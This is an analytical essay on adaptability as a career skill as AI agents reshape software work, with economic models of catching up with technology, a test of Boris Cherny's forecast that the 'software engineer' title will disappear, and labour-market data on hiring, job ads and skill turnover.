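# Adaptability as a career skill when jobs change faster than training

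## Job titles, job content and the time it takes to train

In career advice, adaptability is a worker's ability to learn new tasks and move to new work when demand changes. It has become the usual answer to the fairly new problem of AI changing the content of some jobs faster than people can train for them. Software engineering is the clearest case so far.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, told an audience in Athens on September 12, 2025, that the skill the next generation would need most was "learning how to learn". According to The Independent's *Google's top AI scientist says this is what he thinks*, he argued that because nobody can say what the world will look like in ten years, people should acquire "meta-skills", such as knowing how to approach a new subject, alongside math, science and the humanities. Boser (2026), in *The Future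 Of Work Is About Skills, Not Jobs*, heard much the same in dozens of conversations with workforce experts, policymakers and economists.

Workers seem to agree that they need to keep adapting. ETS's *Adaptability Revealed as the New Foundation of Job Security* (2026) reports a survey that ETS, which runs the TOEFL and GRE tests, commissioned from the Harris Poll. The poll surveyed 32,558 adults online in 18 countries in August and September 2025. It found that 77% of workers said job security now requires continuous evolution, and 77% said they were building new skills, but 71% could not envision the future jobs those skills were for. ETS, which sells assessments, concludes that workers need shared standards and trusted assessments. The survey records only what people believe and say they do, so it is evidence that the advice to adapt is popular, but not that following it works.

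### One engineer's week

Suppose a software engineer works forty hours a week: fourteen writing new code, eight reviewing colleagues' changes, seven tracking down faults, seven in meetings about what to build, and four on tests and documentation. Reviewing one code change is a *task*. The *job content* is the mix of tasks and the hours each takes. A *skill* is the ability to do a kind of task, such as reading unfamiliar code and seeing what it will break, and the engineer can take it to another employer. The *occupation* is the category in which a statistical office counts the engineer. In the United States, that category is "software developers", which is officially classified separately from "computer programmers". The *job title* is the name the employer puts on the contract, such as "senior software engineer" or "member of technical staff".

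Suppose the engineer now starts using an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Time spent writing code drops from fourteen hours a week to four, and time spent reviewing, now mostly the agent's work, rises from eight hours to eighteen. A quarter of the engineer's week has changed, but the job title and the number of engineers at the company have not.

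Job titles and the number of jobs can also change independently. A company could rename all its engineers "product builders" without changing their daily work. Or it could let three of its ten engineers go and keep the other seven on the same mix of work under the same title. Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, forecasts that the title "software engineer" will disappear, but that by itself doesn't imply that anyone will lose a job or have to learn anything.

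For someone deciding what to learn, a job's content matters most, and its title is a poor guide to that content. Adam Leonard, formerly chief analytics officer at the Texas Workforce Commission, told Boser that one of the earliest visible signs of AI disruption will appear in job descriptions rather than titles. Boser gives the example of a human-resources specialist who used to spend hours reading résumés and may now oversee an AI system's assessments of the candidates. That person needs different skills, but a count of job titles would not show the change.

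### Four years of study, seven doublings or sixteen

A bachelor's degree usually takes three or four years and an apprenticeship one to four. A coding bootcamp takes three to six months, and a short course a few days to a couple of months. The *training cycle* is longer than the course, because it runs from the day a school sets the curriculum to the day the trained person starts work. If a university sets its curriculum a year before students arrive, and graduates need six months to find a job, a four-year degree has a training cycle of five and a half years.

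At the end of 2026, AI agents can often finish self-contained software tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. They are weaker where success is a matter of judgment. When the AI evaluation nonprofit METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

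The most widely used measure of the pace of change in AI is METR's "50% time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. In its January update, METR (2026) estimated the horizon at about three and a half minutes for the first version of GPT-4, released in March 2023, and five hours and twenty minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A student who began a four-year degree in the fall of 2022 was in the first year when GPT-4 came out and in the last year when Opus 4.6 did.

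The number of doublings during a course depends on the period used to estimate the trend. METR found a doubling time of 196 days over 2019 to 2025, but 89 days when it included only models released since 2024.

| Training | Assumed length | Doublings at 196 days each | Doublings at 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 4 years | 7.5 | 16.4 |
| Apprenticeship | 3 years | 5.6 | 12.3 |
| Bootcamp | 4 months | 0.6 | 1.3 |
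| Short course | 4 weeks | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Sixteen doublings do not mean that the job has changed sixteen times, partly because the doublings are unequal. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed METR's data and found that tasks taking a person two minutes and tasks taking thirty are almost equally hard for AI, so the climb from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the climb from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The student's first three or so doublings were therefore relatively easy.

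The measure also covers only part of an engineer's work. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can automate jobs. Its tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear success criteria that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't check. The human times are for people new to the project, and an engineer who knows the codebase would often be faster. The latest estimates are also noisy. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks.

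Even so, the change does affect the work people do. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5 on making a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This was one task in a small trial, but it suggests that how engineers spend their week can change from one model to the next.

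Schools also can't easily plan around the trend. In mid-January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March 5, that forecast already looked "much too conservative" to Cotra. A curriculum committee has to look several years further ahead. In ETS's *Adaptability is the Skill of the Moment* (2026), workers report that by the time they have learned something, the market has already moved.

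### The economics of keeping up

The idea that adaptability is a distinct skill with its own economic value is at least sixty years old. Growth theory in the 1960s mostly treated education as making people better at a fixed job. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) proposed ranking jobs by how much adaptation they require. They put running a power saw and diagnosing a fault in a car at the bottom, since the work changed little from year to year, and jobs that require keeping up with improving technology toward the top. They suggested that education matters most in those higher-ranked jobs, because educated people adopt new techniques sooner.

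They put this into two small models. Let $T(t)$ be the best technology known at time $t$, growing at a constant rate $\lambda$, and let $A(t)$ be the technology people actually use. In the first model, practice trails knowledge by a lag $w$, which shrinks as education $h$ rises:

$$A(t) = T(t - w(h)) = T_0\, e^{\lambda (t - w(h))}$$

Suppose extra education cuts the lag from four years to two. If technology improves by 2% a year, the better-educated group works with technology about 4% better than the other group's. At 20% a year, the advantage is about 49%. If technology doesn't improve, both groups use the same technology and the extra education gives no advantage.

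The second model makes the speed of catching up depend on how far behind people are:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \Phi(h)\,[\,T(t) - A(t)\,]$$

Here $\Phi(h)$ is the rate at which people close the gap, and it rises with education. In the long run the gap, as a fraction of the technology in use, settles at $\lambda / \Phi(h)$. If $\lambda$ is zero, the gap closes for anyone with any education, and sooner for those with more, but it never closes if $\lambda$ is positive. The long-run gap is also proportional to $\lambda$, which matters for a fast-moving occupation. When $\lambda$ doubles, the gap doubles for everyone, including the well educated, and people would have to learn twice as fast to keep it at its original size.

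Theodore Schultz, an economist at the University of Chicago, described the skill more broadly in "The Value of the Ability to Deal with Disequilibria" (1975). A disequilibrium occurs when prices or techniques have changed and people have not yet moved their time, land and money to the best new use. People who notice this early and reallocate gain from it. Bowman (1993), in *The Economics of Education in a World of Change*, explains that economists call this "allocative" ability, as opposed to "worker" ability, which is skill at the task itself. An engineer uses worker ability to write good code and allocative ability to notice that the hours would now be better spent on reviewing.

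Schultz's argument, like the two models, implies that the ability to adapt stays valuable only if changes keep coming. Where farming methods have stayed the same for generations, families have long since found the best use of their land and seed, so a talent for spotting better uses doesn't help them. After a single change, people who adapt quickly benefit only until everyone else has caught up.

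Farming offered a good test because thousands of small producers faced the same innovations and made their own decisions. Huffman (1999), in *Human Capital*, reviewed the research. When a technology was new and widely profitable, farmers with more schooling were more likely to adopt it. When it had been around for several years, schooling generally made no difference. The clearest example is Wozniak's study of Iowa cattle feeders in 1976. They could use a feed additive that had been on sale for about a year and growth-hormone implants that had been available much longer. Schooling raised the chance of using the additive but had no effect on the use of implants. However, a later Wozniak study found that education helped with both.

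Huffman's review also covers reduced tillage, a way of preparing a field without a moldboard plow that is profitable on some soils but not others. In Iowa, schooling did not predict who adopted it, but farmers with more schooling came closer to the choice that suited their own farm. This suggests that adaptability can include turning down a new method. The review also describes Huffman's study of how fast Midwestern corn farmers adjusted their use of nitrogen fertilizer, which found that education and public advisory services were substitutes. A good adviser could make up for less schooling, so some of what looks like personal adaptability may be access to information.

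There are reasons for caution in applying these findings to an employed engineer. The studies measure years of schooling, at best a stand-in for adaptability, and Nelson and Phelps conceded that some farmers may be both educated and progressive because they come from prosperous families. The farmers also chose their own methods and kept the profit, whereas much of the gain from an engineer's early mastery of a new tool may go to the employer. Most important, Nelson and Phelps assume that technical progress acts as if it multiplied each worker's labor. A technology that takes over the worker's task outright does not fit that assumption, so their result that education pays more when technology advances faster may not hold.

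### Three meanings of "adaptable"

People who advise workers to be adaptable often confuse three different things. The first is how someone feels about change, a disposition that psychologists measure with questionnaires. ETS similarly sorts workers into "Adaptive Thrivers" (41%), "Anxious Learners" (39%) and "Paralyzed Pessimists" (20%). These labels reflect confidence and a sense of control, but a confident person may still learn slowly.

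Another meaning of adaptability is observed performance in new situations. The farming studies measured this by recording which farmers had changed their cattle feed or fertilizer, regardless of how they felt about the change. This meaning is closest to the definition at the start of this section, and it is the one employers have reason to pay for.

The last is the means to get through a job loss, such as savings, transferable skills and other employers within reach. Economists call this *adaptive capacity*, and some have built an index of it by occupation. It has little to do with temperament. An engineer who loves learning but has a month's savings and lives in a town with one software employer is in a weak position if they lose their job. Another engineer who dislikes every new tool but has two years' savings and a dozen firms nearby can take a course and wait for a suitable post.

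## How to test a forecast that a job title will disappear

A forecast that a job is about to disappear usually reaches workers long before any statistics could confirm it. An engineer who retrains because of a wrong forecast loses months of pay. One who ignores a correct forecast may have to retrain later, with less savings and more people competing for the same posts. Five questions help in deciding how much weight to give a forecast:

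1. What does the forecaster expect to change? "Software engineers are going away" could mean that employers will give the same job a new name, that several roles will merge, that some tasks will leave the job, or that companies will employ fewer people.
2. By when?
3. What is the evidence, and which workplaces does it come from?
4. What does the forecaster gain if people believe it?
5. What result would count as a miss? It's best to settle this before looking at the numbers, because a vague forecast fits almost anything that happens later.

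Many forecasts can't be tested because no outcome would prove them wrong. Barber's *SWE/CS career guide* includes predictions about software jobs from AI researchers and economists. Tamay Besiroglu thought it possible that the software industry would employ half as many workers in the mid-2030s. His forecast is clear about what would change and roughly when, but no outcome could prove it wrong, because he said only that it was possible. Finbarr Timbers expected each company to hire fewer software engineers while the total number grew. That forecast could turn out to be wrong, but nobody could check it by watching layoffs at a few well-known companies.

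### What Boris Cherny forecast

In February, Munis (2026) reported Cherny's forecast in *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*. Cherny said that by the end of the year everyone would code and be a product manager (the person who decides what a piece of software should do). He also said, "The title software engineer is going to start to go away," and that "builder" would replace it.

Claude Code's creator had good reasons to think something large was happening. He had not edited a line of code by hand since November 2025, because Claude Code was writing all of it. In May, in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he described a team in which the manager, who had not coded for 15 years, was coding again, and the product manager and designer were coding too. A year and a half earlier, Claude Code could work for perhaps 30 seconds before going wrong.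 By May, he had hundreds of agents, and sometimes thousands, running for 5 to 20 hours every night.

Cherny had also seen the change outside Anthropic. Speaking to a couple of hundred people at Y Combinator, which funds new startups, he asked who had Claude Code write 100% of their code, and half raised their hands. When he asked who used no AI-written code, one person did. Most winners of a recent Anthropic programming contest were not professional engineers. They included an electrician, a doctor and a carpenter.

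Headlines about "the end of the software engineer" leave out qualifications that Cherny made in the same interview. He said that people take his remark that coding is "solved" out of context, and that he meant the kind of coding he does, on fairly new and simple codebases. The model still makes mistakes on the very large and complicated codebases of some Anthropic customers, including NASA. Typing code used to take up maybe half his day, and he spent the rest talking to users, planning and debugging. In February he was still checking the code that Claude wrote, and he didn't think anyone could be completely hands-off yet.

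He expected some companies to need fewer engineers and others to need many more. His own team was hiring as fast as it could. When Platformer asked him about three years' time, he predicted that 100 times as many people would be writing code, or using agents to write it.

Cherny's forecast of a hundredfold increase in people making software can't be about an occupation, at least in the United States. The country had about 1.7 million software developers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. A hundred times that is about 172 million, slightly more than the 170.3 million jobs of every kind in the Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026). The forecast makes sense only if nearly everyone makes some software as part of other work. Cherny's own comparison is with scribes, who were a small part of the population when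 few people could read and write. Today an accountant writes all day but isn't called a scribe. On this reading, the forecast could come true whether prospects are good or bad for those who now make a living from software.

In February, Cherny forecast that the job title would change, roles would merge and a task would disappear. Cherny did not forecast fewer jobs, although many readers will have thought so.

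### The deadline, the evidence and the stake

The end of 2026 is a clear deadline, but "start to go away" is so vague that a single company renaming its engineers in December would satisfy it. A fairer test is whether employers outside the AI industry use the title noticeably less in job ads or for their own staff by the end of 2026. The forecast would be wrong if those employers kept hiring software engineers and product managers under those titles through the year. The forecast that 100 times more people will make software runs to 2029 and remains open.

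One of Cherny's examples suggests that the deadline was too early. He told Platformer that an Iowan inventor built the first tractor in the 1890s, but the United States did not have more tractors than horses until the 1960s. Early tractors were expensive, farmers had to learn to use them, and a machine that worked for wheat might not work for corn. Cherny thinks AI is going through the same stages on a "speed run". But even at ten times the speed, a seventy-year transition would take seven years, and his forecast allowed about ten months.

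The evidence comes mostly from places where change is easiest. Anthropic makes Claude and organizes the company around it, so new employees are told to ask Claude their questions about the code or about filing expense receipts. A startup with three employees has little old code and no separate departments to merge. Cherny calls his team an early indicator for engineering, and engineering an early indicator for everything else, but both inferences are doubtful. He also argues that companies gained from personal computers only after they threw out their filing cabinets and rebuilt their work around the machines, which is a reason to expect a bank or a hospital to take much longer than Anthropic. Generalizing from AI companies is a common mistake in job forecasts, and an easy one to make because those companies talk about their work so much.

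Cherny also has a stake in the forecast. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and when he made the forecast, the company was planning to sell shares to the public that year. The more companies believe that agents can write all their code, the more they will spend on agents. He may still be right, but his stake is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't sell coding agents. It is also a reason to give his caveats more weight than his headline claim, because admitting that Claude makes mistakes in big customers' codebases doesn't help Anthropic sell it.

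### The case for keeping engineers

Aaron Levie, who runs the document-storage company Box, made the opposite case in Platformer's *The best argument I’ve heard for why AI won't take your job*. He argues that people who get an AI agent to build an app see the first 80% of the job and conclude that they have replaced the engineer, but that the value is in the other 20%. Someone has to host the software, keep it running, respond to security problems, and make sure it still works after forty more changes over the following year.

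Levie acknowledges that engineers spent most of their time writing code, and says this kept them from other things they could have been doing. He doesn't resort to the easy claim that writing code was never really their job. He also expects customers to ask for much bigger projects once they know that an engineer can work faster.

A little arithmetic shows what this argument needs. Suppose agents take over a share $p$ of an engineer's time completely, and everything else takes as long as before. Each engineer's output can then rise by a factor of at most $1/(1-p)$. Barber's guide calls this Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how far speeding up one part of a system can speed up the whole. If the amount of software people want rises by a factor $D$, the number of engineers needed changes from $N_0$ to $N_1$:

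$$\frac{N_1}{N_0} = D\,(1-p)$$

If typing code was half of Cherny's day and agents do all of it, each engineer can produce at most twice as much, and employment holds steady if demand doubles. Levie talks of automating the first 90% of the work and of demands on engineers rising tenfold. With those numbers, the same number of engineers would be needed as before, since $10 \times 0.1 = 1$. For there to be more engineers in three years, as Levie predicts, demand would have to grow more than tenfold, or agents would have to take over less than 90% of the work.

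The formula probably overstates the gain in output, because checking an agent's work takes time the engineer did not spend before. When people say AI has made them 50% more productive, an anonymous contributor to Barber's guide asks whether their manager would say the team has sped up by as much, and they laugh and say no.

Levie's best reason to expect a large rise in demand is that most companies have never had enough good engineers. For two decades, graduates of the top computer science programs mostly went to technology companies, some of which hired too many. Drug companies and carmakers could not compete for them. If a project that once took 30 to 50 engineers now takes 5 to 10, those employers can afford it for the first time. As an example, Levie cites an opening for a "lab automation software adviser" on the careers page of the drugmaker Eli Lilly. His argument is useful because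 readers can check whether new jobs appear where it predicts, which is outside technology companies and often under titles without the word "engineer". Levie also has a financial stake, since Box charges customers for each employee who uses its software.

James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google who used to run the McKinsey Global Institute, distinguishes tasks from jobs in Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*. About a decade ago, the institute found that technology could automate roughly half of all tasks but only about a tenth of occupations in full. Manyika says the share of tasks has since grown a lot, but the share of occupations in which AI could do 90% of the tasks is still below 10%. One reason is that many tasks depend on each other, so the slowest limits how quickly the work gets done. If an agent writes a change in ten minutes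 and a colleague needs a day to review it, customers still wait about a day for it.

Manyika's argument is strong against people who predict that half of all jobs will vanish within two years, and he offers to bet against them. It is weaker against Cherny, who made no such prediction. Manyika himself says developers' work is changing a lot, with more time spent managing agents and less spent fixing bugs. His bank teller example shows that a title can survive this kind of change. Banks still employ tellers, but the job is different from what it was in 1970.

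Some engineers object to the word "builder". In LeadDev's *Claude Code creator says developers will become builders. Do they agree?* (2026), the software engineer Drew DeVault called the label "pretty obnoxious". DeVault says engineers have to understand a system and carefully plan a solution within its constraints before writing any code, and that a machine left to do this will get it wrong. Katie Wokasch, who heads product engineering at the domain-name company name.com, is much more positive about AI. Wokasch welcomes people with no technical background being able to build things, but says experienced engineers still decide what should ship. Engineering makes sure a prototype keeps working once real people use it.

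Wokasch summarizes the new job as "Less syntax. More judgment", much as Cherny describes his own day. Cherny and Levie also agree that more people will make software. They disagree mainly about who can do the work agents leave. Employers have little reason to keep a separate title for engineers if a product manager with an agent can safely change a bank's payment system. But if the change needs someone trained to see what it will break, employers will have to advertise for that person, whatever they call the post.

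### How well agents do the work that is left

Tests of AI-written code give some evidence on this. Cognition's benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades AI-written changes against criteria from open-source maintainers. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero, and the rest earn partial credit. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Cognition found that models still struggle to work out what the user wants, respect unwritten constraints, and foresee the long-term effects of a change. These are close to the skills DeVault and Wokasch describe. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin, so it has little commercial reason to exaggerate what agents get wrong.

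A benchmark score depends on how hard the benchmark's makers choose to make it, so a score of 49.1% doesn't mean that agents can do half of an engineer's job. Cognition deliberately made this benchmark harder than the previous version, on which Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6%. The model solutions now change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average.

Passing automated tests is also easier than satisfying a maintainer. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their projects and would have rejected many that passed the benchmark's tests. They also approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, so METR compared the AI's results with that figure rather than with 100%.

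For now, a product manager can get a working change out of an agent but often can't tell whether the change is good. This favors Levie's side in 2026, but that may soon change because the scores have been rising quickly. Cherny expects that "in a year or two" even understanding the underlying principles will stop mattering.

### The forecast at the end of 2026

Job ads and hiring records are more useful than official statistics, which can't show whether a job title is disappearing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats software engineers as one type of software developer, so if every company renamed its engineers "builders", its count of software developers would not change.

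Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, put together two sets of data in November. One tracks job openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide, and the other tracks hires in the United States. Rachitsky writes a newsletter for product managers, runs a job board and hosts the podcast where Cherny made the forecast, but the data come from outside firms. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) gives figures from the job site Indeed that cover more than technology companies. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives the government's count of software developers for 2024.

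| Measure | Where | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open engineering roles | Technology companies, worldwide | Up 29% in 2024, 15% in 2025 and 2.5% in the past year | Rachitsky |
| Software engineers hired | United States | 239,000 at the 2022 peak, about 113,000 from May 2025 to April 2026 | Rachitsky |
| Software development job ads | United States | Up almost 15% since February 2025, still about 27.5% below pre-pandemic levels | Tech Times UK |
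| Software developers employed | United States | 1,693,800 in 2024, 1,717,800 in 2025 | O*NET OnLine, Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The forecast looks wrong about the job title. Companies were still hiring software engineers by the tens of thousands, although that count ends in April, only two months after the forecast. The best sign of a change in titles comes from Indeed's data, in which ads with "AI" in the job title made up 37% of the growth in software development ads between May 2025 and May 2026. Some of those jobs might have been advertised as plain "software engineer" a year earlier. But 37% of the growth is a much smaller share of all ads. If ads grew by 15%, there would be five or six new ads with "AI" in the title for every hundred ads that existed before. Adding "AI" to a title is also a different change from the one Cherny predicted. The word "builder" has spread more as a description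 than as a title. Rachitsky promotes a course called "Become an AI-Native Builder", and LeadDev reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, divides company roles into "builders", "sellers" and "measurers".

Job openings don't show roles merging either. If companies were combining product managers and engineers into one job, they should be advertising fewer separate product manager jobs. Rachitsky found more open product manager roles than at any time in nearly four years, up 75% from their low in March 2023. Designer openings are at a record low, which would fit with other people taking over design work but could have other causes. None of these figures can show whether a product manager has started writing code while keeping the same title, as happened on Cherny's team.

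Cherny came closest to being right about tasks. GitHub, where many companies and open-source projects keep their code, reported in October that AI agents contributed to one in three proposed code changes, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier. The figure may be too low if it misses code that agents wrote but engineers submitted as their own. The rise was very fast, but one in three is still well short of agents writing all the code, which Cherny expected at many companies by the end of the year.

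An engineer who dismissed the forecast because the title survived would have missed a large change in the work.

### Why hiring fell by half

The fall from 239,000 hires to 113,000 is measured from 2022, the top of a hiring boom. Technology companies had expanded very quickly during the pandemic, so hiring was likely to fall with or without AI. This is the easiest figure in the table to misread, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the fall looks like an effect of AI. Manyika points to research on entry-level jobs in which the sharp decline begins around October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release and well before most companies had adopted it.

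According to Rachitsky, hiring of engineers has fallen 17% since January 2024. If that describes the same series, hiring was about 136,000 a year at the start of 2024, so about four-fifths of the fall from the peak had already happened by then. Claude Code came out more than a year later, in February 2025. Coding agents may have contributed to the last fifth of the fall, but they can't have caused the rest. Earlier chatbots might have had some effect.

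Hiring for a job can fall even while the number of people doing it grows. The number of software developers in the United States rose by about 1.4% between 2024 and 2025, while hiring was dropping. This can happen when fewer people leave their jobs, because companies hire mostly to replace those who leave. The drop in hiring still makes it harder to enter the field, especially for beginners, since senior roles made up 71% of the growth in Indeed's job ads.

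Rachitsky notes that openings have risen 44% since January 2024 while hiring has fallen, and concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find. That may be right, but the openings figure is worldwide and the hiring figure covers the US, so part of the gap could come from companies advertising more jobs abroad. An ad for a job that nobody fills also stays in the count.

The end of the boom doesn't explain the past year's stall in openings as well, because the boom was long over by then. There were fewer open engineering roles in November than in March, and agents are a plausible cause. But Rachitsky's data cover only technology companies, so they would miss the growth that Levie expects elsewhere. Indeed's broader count of software ads rose while its total for all jobs fell 7%. The two series cover different periods and places, so they support Levie only weakly. An engineer can track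 which way demand is going by watching the number of software jobs at banks, manufacturers and drug companies.

Official projections are less helpful than they seem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has lowered its growth projection for software developers twice in a row, from 17.9% for 2023–2033 to 16% for 2024–2034, and then to 10% for 2025–2035. It still expects the occupation to grow faster than the 3.5% projected for all jobs over that last period.

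All of these projections assume that technology will advance at about its historical pace. The Bureau says that if technology moves much faster than it has in the past, its methods "are unlikely to yield reasonable results". It has no data on how much faster productivity would grow in one industry than in another, so it leaves out such a speed-up. The projection of 10% growth is a reasonable guide if Cherny is wrong about the pace of change, but it isn't evidence that he is wrong.

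### Programmers and software developers

The number of Americans counted as "computer programmers" has already been shrinking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts programmers, who write, change and test code, separately from "software developers", who work out what users need and design the software. It says of developers that writing code "is not their primary responsibility", but in practice the line is blurred, and some developers write all their own code. Developers are still paid much more, with a median of $135,980 in May 2025 compared with $100,390 for programmers.

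The number of US programmers fell by 27.5% over two years following ChatGPT's release, while the number of software developers fell by 0.3%, according to a press report summarized in Slashdot's *US Programming Jobs Plunge 27.5% in Two Years*. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the rise in unemployment among programmers looked at least partly like an early effect of AI.

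AI is a better explanation for the difference than the end of the hiring boom, which hit both occupations. AI was already good at turning a clear specification into code and much worse at deciding what the specification should be. But the difference may also come from changes in job titles. If a company gives a programmer some design work and a new title, the statistics may record one programmer fewer and one developer more, though nobody has lost a job. Programmers are a much smaller group, so even a large shift would hardly show in the total for developers. Wagedex's *Software developers*, which republishes the Bureau's projections, lists 4,400 openings a year for programmers, while the Bureau expects about 106,100 for developers and testers together.

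Both things have probably happened, and a count of titles can't separate them. That would require following individual programmers to see how many became developers, moved to other work or stopped working. The Bureau expects the number of programmers to fall another 7.3% by 2035.

The work had changed several times before this, but people kept calling it programming. Cherny's grandfather programmed in the Soviet Union with punch cards, and before that programming could mean a room full of people, often women, doing calculations on paper. For someone in the occupation in 2022, the best guide to what came next was how much of the week they spent turning other people's designs into code. A "software engineer" who did little else had much the same reason to worry as a "programmer".

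## How to measure how fast an occupation is changing

Most of the statistics people use to judge how fast an occupation is changing track things that are easier to count than how workers spend their time. These include the skills employers name in job ads, the number of people in each occupation, and employment in occupations with high *AI exposure*, meaning that AI could do or speed up a large share of their tasks. A programmer in 2022 could have estimated how much of the week went into turning other people's designs into code, but the official count of programmers leaves that out. To measure the work itself, someone has to keep a diary of the hours spent on each task.

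These measures can differ widely for the same job. A diary would show a large change for the engineer who handed ten hours of coding a week to an AI agent, but the occupational statistics would show none, because the engineer is still a software developer.

### Skills in job ads

Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared job ads from 2007 with ads from 2019. Burning Glass Technologies, a data company, collected the ads from more than 40,000 job boards and company websites. Its software turned the text of each ad into a list of skills, from "problem-solving" to JavaScript. The lists included about 15,000 different skills, and the average ad asked for nine.

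For each occupation, Deming and Noray worked out the share of ads that asked for each skill in each year. They then added up the changes, counting falls as well as rises:

$$\text{SkillChange}_o = \sum_{s} \left| \left(\frac{\text{ads asking for skill } s}{\text{all ads}}\right)_{2019} - \left(\frac{\text{ads asking for skill } s}{\text{all ads}}\right)_{2007} \right|$$

Suppose employers in some occupation ask for only three skills. The share of ads naming Adobe Flash falls from 40% to 5%, the share naming Python rises from 10% to 50%, and debugging stays at 60%. The score is the sum of the changes, ignoring their direction, so it is 0.35 + 0.40 + 0, or 0.75. Deming and Noray also scale the scores so that an occupation doesn't look fast-changing just because its ads have become longer or more numerous.

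If every ad drops one skill and adds another, the score is 2. Computer occupations scored 4.8, about what they would score if the average ad had replaced two or three of its skills in twelve years.

| Occupation group | Skill change, 2007–2019 |
|---|---|
| Computer occupations | 4.80 |
| Advertising, marketing and sales managers | 4.04 |
| Engineers | 3.77 |
| Financial specialists | 3.75 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 3.44 |
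| Average | 3.01 |
| College and university teachers | 2.05 |
| School teachers | 1.64 |
| Cooks and food preparation workers | 1.38 |
| Drivers | 1.27 |

Deming and Noray also counted ads that asked for at least one "new" skill. They defined a skill as new if it was common in 2019 but absent or at least twenty times rarer in 2007. They compared ads from the same employer for the same occupation in the same city. About 29% of all ads in 2019 asked for a new skill, compared with 47% of ads for computer and mathematical jobs and under 20% of ads for jobs in education and law.

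In computer and engineering jobs, about 41% of ads asked for a new skill, whether the job was entry-level or required twelve years of experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29% for entry-level jobs to 24% for jobs requiring four or more years.

The ranking is useful, but it probably understates change in licensed occupations. If medical schools start teaching a new technique, hospitals don't need to mention it in their job ads, because they know recent graduates have learned it. The score also compares only two years, so it misses a skill that became popular in 2011 and died out by 2017. Some of the change it measures may be only in wording, such as employers writing "collaboration" where they used to write "teamwork".

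Job ads describe the person an employer hopes to find, and the more common error is to treat them as a description of the work. A manager may add "experience with AI agents" because competitors have, and then hire someone who never uses one. Some ads don't lead to a hire. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites work by Wiles and Horton suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

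More recent figures on skill turnover come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in them. Lightcast's *Speed of Skill Change* (2025) puts computer scientists and developers among the most disrupted occupations, and finds that jobs at the top of its scale have had more than twice the skill turnover of the average job. Lightcast, which now owns the Burning Glass data, sells job-ad data to employers, and the report urges them to start retraining their staff. Deming and Noray, who had no such product to sell, ranked computer jobs similarly. The report's claim that "every job is changing" is less informative, since any job will show some turnover if the list of skills is long enough.

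A worker can make a small version of this measure by saving fifty ads for the same job, at the same level and in the same region, and another fifty a year later. With samples this small, even if 30% of employers want a particular skill in both years, the share of ads asking for it will typically differ by about seven percentage points by chance. The formula ignores the direction of each change, so these errors add up instead of canceling out. Twenty such skills would give a score of about 1.5, higher than the score for drivers, even if nothing had changed. It's safer to follow a handful of skills and ignore any change smaller than about twenty points.

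### How workers are spread across occupations

Another approach is to ask how much the mix of occupations in the whole economy has shifted. Let $s_{o,0}$ be the share of workers in occupation $o$ at the start and $s_{o,1}$ the share at the end. The usual measure is half the sum of the absolute changes:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{o} \left| s_{o,1} - s_{o,0} \right|$$

If three occupations have 50%, 30% and 20% of workers, and these shares become 40%, 35% and 25%, the changes are 10, 5 and 5 percentage points. Half their sum is 10 points, so at least ten workers in every hundred would have to switch occupations to turn the old mix into the new one. Halving the sum avoids counting each of these workers twice, once in the occupation they left and again in the one they joined.

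The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracks the US occupational mix to look for effects of AI. Its researchers described their first results in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, which compares the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with the years after computers and the internet came into commercial use. The mix changed slightly faster than in those earlier periods, but the faster change had started before ChatGPT came out. They also found no rise in the share of unemployed people who came from occupations exposed to AI.

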